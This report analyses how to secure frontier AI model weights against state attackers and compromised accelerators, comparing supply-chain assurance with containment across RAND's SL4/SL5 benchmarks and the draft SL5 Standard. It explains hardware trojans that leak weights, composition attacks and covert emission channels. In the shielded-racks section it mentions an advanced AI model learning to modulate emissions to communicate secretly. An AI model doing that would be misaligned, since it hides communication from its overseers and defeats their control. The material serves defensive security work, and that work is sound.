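# Untrusted chips and the highest security levels for frontier AI model weights

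## Two ways to deal with a chip that may be compromised

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. They hold nearly everything the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In recent years, security specialists have tried to work out how a developer could keep the weights of its most capable ("frontier") models from a major power's intelligence service. Such a service could steal passwords, recruit an employee or break into a building. It could also tamper with the model's chips long before they reach the developer. To guard against tampering, the developer can either try to make sure that its chips aren't compromised or design the computing cluster so that a compromised chip is of little use to an attacker.

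### What a thief gets

Running a stolen frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights skips the data collection, computing and algorithmic work, but still needs hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture (the layout of its layers), which it may be possible to work out from the weights. Once the model is running, nobody monitors or restricts how the thief uses it.

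States have a further motive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, focuses mainly on developers whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. Such a model could speed up the development of its successors, so a rival government would have good reason to steal it or, failing that, sabotage it.

The size of the weights helps the defender, because very large files are hard to move unnoticed. In 2024, RAND estimated that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow.

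### Where the weights lie readable

Modern AI runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Network cards and switches carry the model weights from storage to a server, where the host processor, an ordinary CPU, passes them to the accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this path for NVIDIA's H100 with its strongest protections switched on.

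Disks and network cards need to handle only encrypted data. The CPU decrypts the weights inside a private region of its memory, encrypts them again with a key that it shares with the GPU, and leaves them in a staging area that both chips can reach. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on cards, and decrypts them into a protected part of its own memory. The weights must be unencrypted there for the GPU to compute with them. Large models run across several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVLink carries unencrypted data in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and encrypted data in the newer Blackwell generation.

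Without these protections, the weights are much more exposed. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites an attack named Hermes, in which someone with physical access to the machine extracts an entire neural network from unencrypted PCIe traffic. Encrypting the traffic prevents this attack. The draft SL5 Standard would go further by keeping data encrypted from its origin until it is inside the accelerator, so that the CPU never has the weights in readable form. The accelerator must still hold them in readable form.

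### What a bad chip could do

Untrusted silicon means chips that the defender assumes somebody may have altered during design, fabrication or packaging. A hidden malicious change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware trojan. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) describes its two usual parts, a trigger that activates the trojan and a payload that does the damage. The trigger may be a counter that reaches a set value months after testing has ended. An attacker can insert a trojan at any phase of the supply chain, and an attack made earlier costs less and spreads further.

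A trojan can have three aims, which *TrojanWhisper* (2024) illustrates with small circuits:

- It can leak data, by opening a hidden channel to the outside.
- It can stop the machine, as when an encryption circuit ceases to encrypt once it meets a certain input.
- It can corrupt results, as when a receiver inverts every bit that arrives after one particular byte.

Researchers have built the last kind for AI hardware. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* (2026) entered while software translated a neural network into an accelerator design. It left the model and its weights untouched, passed every check in the design flow, and lowered the finished device's accuracy with little change in its speed.

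Proposals for protecting weights mostly deal with leaks. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not sabotage. The draft SL5 Standard also covers the integrity and availability of models, but its most distinctive measures are meant to prevent theft.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a hardware trojan that leaks weights from small wireless devices. The paper assumes that the attacker is, or has paid, the chip's designer or its foundry (the factory that fabricates it). The trojan reads weights out of memory and hides them in each Wi-Fi frame's preamble, the fixed pattern that lets a receiver synchronize. It stores 256 slightly different versions of the pattern, one for each possible byte, so a spy within radio range can read one byte per frame while ordinary receivers synchronize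 as usual. Adding the trojan raised logic use on the test board from 31 to 32 percent. Over a good connection, the largest test model leaked within two hours.

The prototype is some way from a data center. The board had no room for an accelerator, so the team fed in the weights from outside, arguing that the trojan needs nothing except access to the memory. The models were also tiny. The number of frames required is

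N_f = (N_w × p) / (8 × B)

where N_w is the number of weights, p the bits per weight and B the bytes leaked per frame. A model with a trillion weights of eight bits each would take a trillion frames at this rate, or about 32 years at a thousand frames a second. A data-center accelerator has far faster ways out than a Wi-Fi preamble, and thousands of chips could each send a share, so a defender should not take comfort from the 32 years. The formula does show what a defender would want to control, namely how many bytes get out in total.

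### Checking the chip, or limiting it

Supply-chain assurance covers every measure that gives reason to believe a chip has not been compromised, including vetting makers, inspecting and testing chips, and mathematically verifying designs. A pharmacy works this way when it buys only from licensed wholesalers and rejects any box with a broken seal. If the checks are good, the pharmacist can use the product without further worry.

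Architectural containment limits what a compromised chip can do, through isolation, a cap on outgoing data, shielding against radio signals, or several independent layers of defense. Similarly, a shop can limit theft by moving cash from its till to a safe every hour. The owner doesn't need to know which cashier steals, because no cashier can take more than an hour's sales at once.

Assurance is attractive because a chip known to be trustworthy doesn't need to be contained, but buyers can find out very little about a chip. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to piece together the H100's security design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. When they read the whole block of control registers that the GPU exposes to its host, 1,042 fields still returned values with the protections on, and no public document explains what those fields are for. Nobody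 suspected that chip of being compromised. Looking for a few hundred malicious transistors among billions is even harder, and the buyer usually has no trusted copy of the design to compare against.

Containment does not require that knowledge. It is inconvenient, because whatever hinders a compromised chip from sending data also hinders a sound one, and it works only if the defender has found every route by which data could leave.

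### Why encryption and attestation do not settle the matter

Cloud providers and chip makers offer what appears to be a third way, called confidential computing. It runs software in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine so that even the operating system and its administrators cannot read what runs inside. Attestation lets an outsider check this environment remotely. The device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and the outsider compares this with the expected values before sending anything secret. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential computing on Blackwell systems protects the weights in the CPU, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and on NVLink.

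Encryption cannot protect model weights from a trojan inside the accelerator, because the accelerator decrypts the weights in the course of its normal work. The trojan may not even have to send out the weights. The accelerator also holds the 32-byte session keys for the PCIe link, and if the trojan leaked those, an accomplice who had recorded the encrypted traffic could decrypt it.

Attestation relies on a unique secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines this key with measurements of its own firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 records. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of some piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier traces the signature back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list that NVIDIA publishes. This catches problems such as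 counterfeit cards, outdated firmware and altered settings, but it doesn't catch a trojan in the circuitry, because the fingerprints cover only firmware and configuration. If somebody changed the circuit layout before fabrication, every chip from that production run would still receive a genuine key, load genuine firmware and produce a valid report.

Any such scheme starts from a root of trust, the component whose correct behavior all the other security checks on a device depend on. The Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* says this component confirms, before the machine starts up, that no malicious code is present. Each layer can then check the next, but nothing checks the root itself. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives as one definition "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian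 security glossary, quotes an international standard as saying that the component must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

Nertney and Mandakolathur present attestation as the step that confirms that hardware vendors "did the right thing", and write that vendors give buyers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping. That is plausible for a card that somebody swapped or reprogrammed on the way, but not for a change made at the factory, because the suspect chip itself produces the evidence. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that if chip makers colluded with a spy agency, nothing in the protocol would stop them from issuing valid attestations. The survey adds that such attestations would let a fake environment join a network but would not necessarily open one that is already running. Attestation can also fail on an uncompromised chip.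 According to *πCreds* (2026), attackers with physical access can extract an attestation key by inserting a device on the memory connection, which voids the guarantees.

Confidential computing is valuable for using a machine whose owner or operator one does not trust, but it is not designed to protect against a hostile chip maker. Engineers know about its limits. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of large models, lists trustworthy H100 hardware among its assumptions. NVIDIA's own threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

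### Levels of attacker and levels of security

How much of this a developer needs to worry about depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level should withstand attackers up to the matching class. The definitions below follow *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that reproduces them and extends the scheme to research know-how.

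| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Typical case | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
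| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The definitions of the higher security levels are more hedged. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system is one that somebody "could plausibly" claim thwarts most operations of the highest class.

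Chip tampering is mainly a threat from the more capable attackers. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated hardware supply-chain attacks as substantially harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary physical access, manufacturing contacts or persistence. They were judging threats to know-how, but attackers trying to steal weights face the same obstacles. An OC5 operation has a billion dollars and years to work, so it could compromise a foundry or a design team. This doesn't establish whether any state has tampered with an AI accelerator.

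A security level by itself names only an attacker and a result. RAND attaches a list of suggested measures to each level, and from SL4 upward it no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at security-critical points, but a developer could aim for the same level mainly through assurance or mainly through containment. To tell which of the two a proposal or a working system really leans on, one can ask: **if the accelerator itself is hostile, which of the listed measures still hold?**

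Containment assumes that the accelerator is compromised, so it can't rely on anything the accelerator does for itself, such as encrypting its links, refusing to run unsigned code, or attestation. It can still rely on outside measures, such as a separate device that limits outgoing data or a shielded rack that blocks radio signals. The limiting device must also be trustworthy, though, and one from the same compromised factory might fail together with the accelerator. Containment therefore still requires some assurance, but for parts that may be simple enough to inspect rather than for a processor with billions of transistors.

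## RAND's 2024 benchmarks for Security Levels 4 and 5

Thiergart and colleagues took the term SL5 from RAND's 2024 report. The report sets a benchmark for each level, which is a list of the measures RAND judged to be the minimum for stopping the matching class of attacker. The benchmarks are cumulative, so an SL5 system must also meet the four below it. RAND meant them as a guide for security teams and said explicitly that they are not a complete standard.

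### How RAND chose the measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 by the count in its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others worked in national security or the security industry. With their help, RAND compiled 38 ways to steal model weights and gave each one a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. RAND first assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack, then revised the lists over several rounds of consultation.

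The scores are rough estimates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

The benchmarks also contain little about tampered accelerators. RAND lists compromised GPUs among the ways to attack a machine-learning supply chain, but its real-world examples of such attacks all involve software, such as a malicious package slipped into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its best precedent for hardware in general is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company, weakened its products and read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

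The experts did score a closely related attack, planting a backdoor in a product that controls access. They gave both classes of state attacker, OC4 and OC5, a 2 (a 20 to 40 percent chance). Bribery got a 4 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5. A state that wants a poorly protected company's weights would therefore probably start by bribing employees. But SL4 and SL5 are supposed to close off the easier routes, which makes tampering with chips more attractive by comparison.

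### Sorting the hardware measures

RAND doesn't distinguish between checking a chip and limiting it. Sorted that way, and tested against a hostile accelerator, its main hardware measures for SL4 and SL5 look like this:

| Level | Measure | Approach | If the accelerator is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 | Source-code audit of all hardware | Assurance | The audit has missed the problem |
| SL4 | Confidential computing | Assurance | Fails, because the accelerator itself enforces it |
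| SL4 | Weights only in physically separate setups | Containment | Holds |
| SL4 | Output limit enforced in hardware | Containment | Holds if the limiting part is honest |
| SL4 | Simple dedicated hardware at every outside interface | Containment | Holds if the interface hardware is honest |
| SL4 | No unneeded radios, speakers or ports | Containment | Holds, though a chip can still give off signals |
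| SL5 | Formal verification of key components | Assurance | Still useful for the parts around the accelerator |
| SL5 | Hardware made in-house or recommended by highly reliable sources | Assurance | The vetting has missed the problem |
| SL5 | Frequent inspection of devices | Assurance | Misses changes inside the chip |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network | Containment | Holds |
| SL5 | Hardware security module for machine learning | Mostly assurance | Fails inside the module; the SL4 limits around it hold |
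| SL4, SL5 | Four, then eight, independent security layers | Either | Depends on how many layers presuppose an honest accelerator |

### Checking the hardware

At SL3, RAND asks only that a developer buy from reputable, independent suppliers and avoid companies that face allegations of espionage. At SL4, all hardware must undergo "source-code auditing" and be validated as secure. RAND doesn't spell out what such an audit covers. Engineers write chip designs in a kind of programming language, and chips also run firmware, so an auditor with access to both could look for a backdoor planted by a designer, but would not find changes made later at the foundry.

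The vendor would also have to provide the code. RAND notes that network cards and GPUs "are currently a particularly large gap". A gap is most dangerous in these two components because the GPU holds the weights in readable form and the network card could send them out.

Confidential computing belongs with the assurance measures too. RAND attaches three conditions to its use at SL4:

- The trusted execution environment must resist physical attack, which the GPU versions of the time did not.
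- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside this environment and never leave it.
- The environment must run only audited, signed code that outputs the model's response and nothing else.

With a GPU that does the decrypting and the arithmetic, the defender has to take that GPU's word for all three.

SL5 adds formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does exactly what its specification requires. RAND limits this to components on which the security of the weights depends, such as the interface between the protected machines and the outside world. An interface like this has few functions, so a proof is realistic. The proof covers only the design, so the buyer must still trust that the factory built what the engineers verified.

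For everything else at SL5, a developer must either make the hardware itself or buy products that "highly reliable, well-informed, and discriminating sources" have vetted and recommended. RAND's example is a short list of trusted suppliers from the national security community. A developer that designed its own accelerator would no longer have to trust an outside designer, but it would still have to trust the foundry unless it also owned a chip factory.

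SL5 also calls for meticulous inspections, for example every week, of all devices in the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. These inspections would catch tampering by a spy who got into the building, but not a trojan in the silicon, which leaves none of these signs.

### Limiting what leaves

The containment measures for SL4 allow a developer to keep weights only in "protected setups" that are physically separate from the outside world and have a few defined connections to it. A setup can be as small as one device or as large as a data center. If it is a data center, the limits apply to all traffic between it and the outside, including the developer's own offices. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet these requirements, though a more specialized service might.

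Everything that crosses the boundary has to pass through hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND suggests chips with a fixed or preconfigured function that accept only a simple set of requests, such as running the model on some text. A hostile accelerator behind such a device can't open its own connections. It can send information out only in answers that the device would pass on anyway.

RAND then limits how much may pass, in three different ways:

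- At SL3, the limit is one of several options for researchers who want to run their own code on the weights. Their total output should stay below a small share of the weights' size, for example 1 percent a year. RAND's illustration is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour.
- At SL4, the limit covers all continuous output from the protected setup, and hardware must enforce it, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. The total must not exceed a certain share of the weights' size per year, for example 5 percent.
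- At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network, counting every form of communication.

RAND presents the 5 percent threshold as provisional and calls for more research on it. The SL5 figure is the same for models of every size, so for any model under 12 terabytes it is looser than 5 percent a year. RAND also warns against measuring the limit by the size of the file on disk, because a thief might copy only four bits of each weight and still have a good model. Many models consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the whole.

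The remaining measures address unofficial routes out of the setup. At SL4 the operator removes or disables cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and USB ports that the setup doesn't need, and keeps phones and laptops away from it. At SL5 the operator must physically remove or disable these components, since a software setting could be reversed. An SL4 operator must also test the setup's boundary by attacking it. The operator runs software inside the setup that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, and a team of people looks for more creative ways out. These tests are useful because they assume nothing about who the attacker is. However, a software test can't imitate everything a rigged chip could do, such as varying its power draw in a pattern that a receiver can read.

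### Independent security layers

RAND's requirement for independent security layers starts at SL3 with two layers and rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the defender believes it would remain secure even if all the others failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if any layer fails.

RAND calls for eight independent layers because of software flaws. A leading state may hold dozens of "zero-days", flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about, and can use them to break through several defenses in a row. The rule also matters for malicious chips. Suppose a developer counts memory encryption, attestation and a ban on unsigned code as three layers, but the accelerator performs all three. A single trojan then defeats them together, so they aren't independent by RAND's definition. Taken literally, the rule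 lets at most one of the eight layers depend on the accelerator being trustworthy. That would be a stronger containment requirement than any single item on the list. RAND gives no example of a complete set of eight, and it isn't obvious that anyone could find that many.

### Two ways to hold the weights at SL5

RAND offers two options for storing weights at SL5, and they fare very differently if the accelerator is hostile.

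The first is a completely isolated network. Nothing leaves it, not even a printed page, until several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. Such transfers should be rare. The data leaves encrypted, on media that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs. People work with the system in person and never alone.

A hostile accelerator in this network can still read all the weights, but the network gives it no way to send them out. It could try to turn nearby hardware into a transmitter. RAND cites experiments in which malware made a computer's memory connection emit Wi-Fi signals, used disk cables as radio antennas and sent data as ultrasound through a built-in speaker. Each method needs a receiver nearby, which should be hard to place because SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. Many specialists also consider such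 channels too slow for a complete set of weights. They are fast enough for an encryption key, but a thief would also need the encrypted file. The attacker's most promising remaining route is to hide weights inside data that the reviewers approve.

All this assumes that the isolation works. One expert told RAND that automated tests detect unintended communication about 300 times a year on secret and top-secret government networks, which are supposed to have no connection to the internet.

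The second option adapts the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. The organizations that issue the internet's most important security certificates protect their master keys with HSMs. RAND proposes a version for machine learning that would hold the entire model, run it, and perform limited fine-tuning (further training on new data). Its hardware would make any other use impossible, including reading out the weights. RAND asks for a tamper-proof shell around the device that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, because that US standard for cryptographic modules has only four levels. RAND presumably meant Level 4, the highest.

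RAND considers the module far more robust than anything else in its report. No employee could copy the weights, a burglar would have to get through the shell, and a careless administrator would have few settings to get wrong. The ranking reverses if the chip maker is hostile, because a trojan in the chip would already be inside the shell, and the module itself enforces the rule that weights never come out. RAND places the module within an SL4 protected setup, so the output limit and the dedicated interface hardware still apply, and the connections to the outside add noise and delays to disrupt hidden signals. A hostile module would therefore face roughly the containment of SL4, which is much weaker than an isolated network. A model in commercial use also constantly answers outsiders, so the trojan could hide data in those answers, and its accomplice could be an ordinary customer.

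RAND leaves open the module's internal design, which would determine how much of the module the defender has to trust. If a small, formally verified chip sat at the exit and an ordinary accelerator did the computing behind it, the defender would have to trust mainly the small chip. But RAND calls for formal verification of all hardware that is critical to the weights, and that seems to include the whole module. This would be much harder to meet, because nobody is close to proving the correctness of an entire data-center accelerator.

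A developer can't keep a model only in an isolated network, the safer option, because customers need to reach it over the internet. RAND expects training, and some or all research, to take place in an isolated network, and every production deployment to use the modules, whether the model serves the public, the developer's own staff or a customer on the customer's premises. The modules would be the only storage devices allowed to leave the isolated network. A model would therefore lose much of its protection against a hostile accelerator on release.

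In 2024, RAND knew of no existing module of this kind. It listed several unsolved problems, including how to copy weights between modules when demand rises and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning. This seems inconsistent with RAND's statement that it had avoided measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown.

### What the experts disputed

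The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND reports that opinions varied especially on supply-chain attacks, which researchers and ordinary security teams rarely encounter.

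Experts had what RAND calls "heated debate" about limits on output. Some thought the limits extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate users. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. In general, they argued most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

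Confidential computing, by contrast, had overwhelming support as the next strategic step. The experts therefore agreed on a measure that fails if the accelerator is hostile, but disagreed about one that would still work. RAND asked about theft in general, and most thieves don't control chip manufacturing, so this doesn't show that the experts considered hostile accelerators and dismissed them. Nor should the benchmarks be cited as expert agreement on how to deal with untrusted chips. RAND adds that the experts agreed more on which measures belong on each list than on which of them contribute most to security.

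### Out of reach in 2024

RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It judged that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that some of the necessary changes might take years. It also thought a developer would probably need help from the national security community. The benchmarks suggest that this help would include a list of trusted suppliers, advice on tamper-proof shells, and the full specifications for rooms that hold top-secret material. A company can build much of the containment on its own, but it has little hope of vetting a foreign foundry without help from an intelligence service.

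Even a complete SL5 system would leave sabotage largely unaddressed, because RAND considered only theft. A trojan can corrupt a model's answers without sending anything out, so an output limit doesn't stop it. RAND touches only indirectly on trojans that stop machines. It warns that an attacker might disable an important service in the hope that engineers rushing to repair it will connect a debugging device to the isolated network. An SL5 operator must therefore leave the system down rather than break a security rule. This prevents the theft, but an attacker who only wanted to take the system down would still succeed.

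### What RAND has issued since

RAND has since produced a standard for SL3. NIST (2026) scheduled RAND's Jair Aguirre to present it at a July meeting on AI data center security. An SL3 standard can reasonably leave out altered chips, since criminals and insiders are unlikely to have a chip maker's cooperation.

According to the report on research know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also from July 2026, a developer that wants to protect its methods must first protect its weights to a suitable level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods. The report introduces supply-chain assurance at the third of its own five levels. At the top two, it adds "compartmentalized supply chains", which presumably means dividing the work so that no supplier sees too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the warning that some measures may require government support, and advise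 companies that might need the top levels to start planning supply-chain verification now.

The biggest change is RAND's conclusion, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, provided the facilities only run trained models. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts, which exchange data using formally verified protocols and diodes that physically allow traffic in only one direction. Components that need high assurance have as few functions as possible, which makes them easier to verify. The design relies mainly on containment and concentrates assurance on the parts that enforce it. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) takes a similar approach. It starts with the losses the operator wants to prevent, before listing any threats, and treats connectivity, the flow of materials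 and the presence of people as design trade-offs.

In two years, RAND went from calling this level of security "not possible" to saying it could be achieved "today", but for a much narrower kind of facility. Such a facility would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concedes that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. It proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

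## The SL5 Standard of 2026

RAND's August 2026 design is for centers that only run finished models. The draft SL5 Standard covers the earlier period when a developer is still training a model and using it internally. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026. No later version seems to have followed, since *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a page from a web edition updated on June 4, still gives the version as 0.1.

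### Who wrote it, and for whom

The six authors belong to the Security Level 5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The task force dates from March 2025. The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, leads the task force with Lisa Thiergart. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data center operators and chip providers. By March 2026 the technical group alone had 100 members.

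The draft's acknowledgments list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, with the caveat that they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The provisional list includes nobody from NVIDIA or AMD, although the draft places heavy demands on accelerator makers.

The SL5 Standard is designed to stop an attacker at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its successors by itself.

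The SL5 Standard argues that such a lab would gain more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it. Keeping the model for its own use also spares the lab the problem, raised by RAND, of how to serve customers from an isolated network. Version 0.1 therefore sets no rules for serving a protected model to the public. In *Security*, a talk from the Task Force's first months, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a lab at SL5 could continue to offer inference (running a trained model) at all.

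The Task Force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It does not expect them to adopt the whole package now. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Later versions are meant to add the many ordinary controls that an SL5 site would also need, starting from the Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold classified data.

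### An isolated network with a smaller one inside

The outermost measure is an air gap. The SL5 Network, on which the lab develops, trains and uses its protected models, has no connection to any outside network. The standard allows it to link several data centers and even an office in San Francisco. In her talk, Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines.

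Every site must follow physical rules adapted from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance needs an escort. The lab's own security chief certifies that a site complies. The SL5 Standard lists as an open question whether this self-certification is worth much compared with government accreditation.

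Encrypted lines connect the sites. The air gap thus separates the SL5 Network from other people's networks, but an attacker could still tap a cable between two sites.

The SL5 Network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, the only places where systems may access the protected weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's inner workings all happen there. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Only approved software may run in an enclave, and the lab has to test and sign every program first. Researchers can't write and run code interactively.

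Those rules would make most research very slow, so the SL5 Standard puts as much of it as possible outside the enclave. For example, a protected model might design an experiment inside the enclave while its code runs on a confined machine elsewhere in the SL5 Network. The looser rules there allow code that nobody has fully reviewed.

### The limit on outgoing data

At the enclave's boundary, hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to be so low that copying out the weights would take impractically long, even if every other defense had failed and nobody had noticed the attempt. The draft gives no figure and leaves the right thresholds as another open question. A lab would choose a limit to suit the size of its model and the attacker it fears. It would need a separate calculation to find how low the limit must be against an accelerator that compresses and hides data.

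The SL5 Standard states that the cap assumes the weights are much larger than whatever the enclave legitimately needs to send out, and that the lab needs other controls if they aren't.

The SL5 Standard also suggests ways to work within a low limit on outgoing data. The lab could move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove a model's intermediate reasoning from the answers it sends out. It could also send out only the outline of an experiment and let a less capable model outside fill in the details. Anything that exceeds the limit has to be encrypted and moved on physical media.

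This could rule out training one model across several data centers, because the sites would normally exchange large updates constantly. The SL5 Standard suggests one speculative workaround, in which several sites do reinforcement learning and swap their updates once a day on physical media, but it acknowledges that such training may be infeasible.

A hostile accelerator in an enclave would face two successive barriers, neither of which it controls. Any data it slipped past the cap would reach the SL5 Network, not the internet, so the attacker would still need an accomplice or a second weakness to get it out. However, the SL5 Standard doesn't specify how to build the hardware that enforces the cap, and its only rules on who may supply that hardware are the ones that apply to suppliers in general.

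### Shielded racks

An accelerator could also bypass the network by using nearby circuits as a radio transmitter, as malware did in the experiments that RAND cited. US agencies call the study and suppression of such leaks TEMPEST. The draft bans wireless devices from all areas that house the SL5 Network and calls for radio shielding around them. It also calls for conditioned power, so that nobody can infer the machines' activity from the power line.

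Racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding. They must meet an NSA specification that demands 100 decibels of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, or an equivalent. Attenuation in decibels is

A = 10 × log₁₀(P_in / P_out)

where P_in is a signal's power without the shield and P_out its power with the shield in place. At 100 decibels, the shield weakens the signal ten billion times. A one-watt transmitter inside the rack would seem, from outside, to have a tenth of a billionth of a watt. The Wi-Fi signals that carried stolen weights in the experiment by Barbaza and colleagues fall within this frequency range.

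Thiergart and colleagues give two reasons for the racks: foreign spies can reconstruct secrets from stray emissions, and an advanced AI model might learn to modulate those emissions to communicate in secret. They don't mention trojans here, but the shielding would also apply to a trojan that modulated emissions in this way.

The SL5 Standard leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building. It also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several protected areas share. Isolation matters because a chip can vary its heat and power draw as well as its radio emissions, and even a shielded rack needs cooling and a power supply.

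### What the accelerator must do

The draft also relies on defenses inside the chips. A lab must write these security features into its purchase contracts with accelerator makers:

| Feature | What the accelerator must do | What this mainly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in root of trust | Hold an identity key from the factory, store keys out of the host computer's reach, sign attestations | Impostor devices and altered firmware |
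| Device-controlled memory isolation | Deny the host access to sensitive memory, whatever the host's administrator orders | A compromised host |
| Encrypted interconnects | Encrypt all data it sends to other accelerators | Somebody tapping the links between chips |
| Signed code | Refuse any firmware or program without a valid signature | Malicious software |
| Tamper protection | Resist or detect attacks on its cores and memory, and perhaps erase its secrets | A thief with laboratory tools |

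These features let weights pass safely through an untrusted host. The data arrives encrypted from its source. The accelerator locks the host out of part of its memory, decrypts the data there and does the computation. It then encrypts the results before letting the host back in. If these steps happened in a different order, the host could read the decrypted data. Accelerators also check each other's identity directly, so a compromised host can't insert an impostor between them.

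Checking signatures on individual programs isn't enough. The SL5 Standard warns of "composition attacks", in which a compromised host runs approved operations, each harmless on its own, in a harmful order. For example, one approved operation might copy data from one area of memory to another, and a second might send the contents of the destination area to the host. The host could then obtain the weights by copying them with the first operation and running the second.

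The SL5 Standard identifies two promising remedies. One comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, in which the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The other is to merge the operations into larger blocks ("fused kernels") and verify that these can't leak data, whether alone or in combination. A lab could take the second approach without the chip maker's help, but it might complicate the lab's software.

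Accelerators on sale in March 2026 did not meet all the listed requirements. The draft calls for the accelerator to control both memory isolation and code verification, but says that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips both depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU. Commercial makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and existing products had no mechanism against composition attacks.

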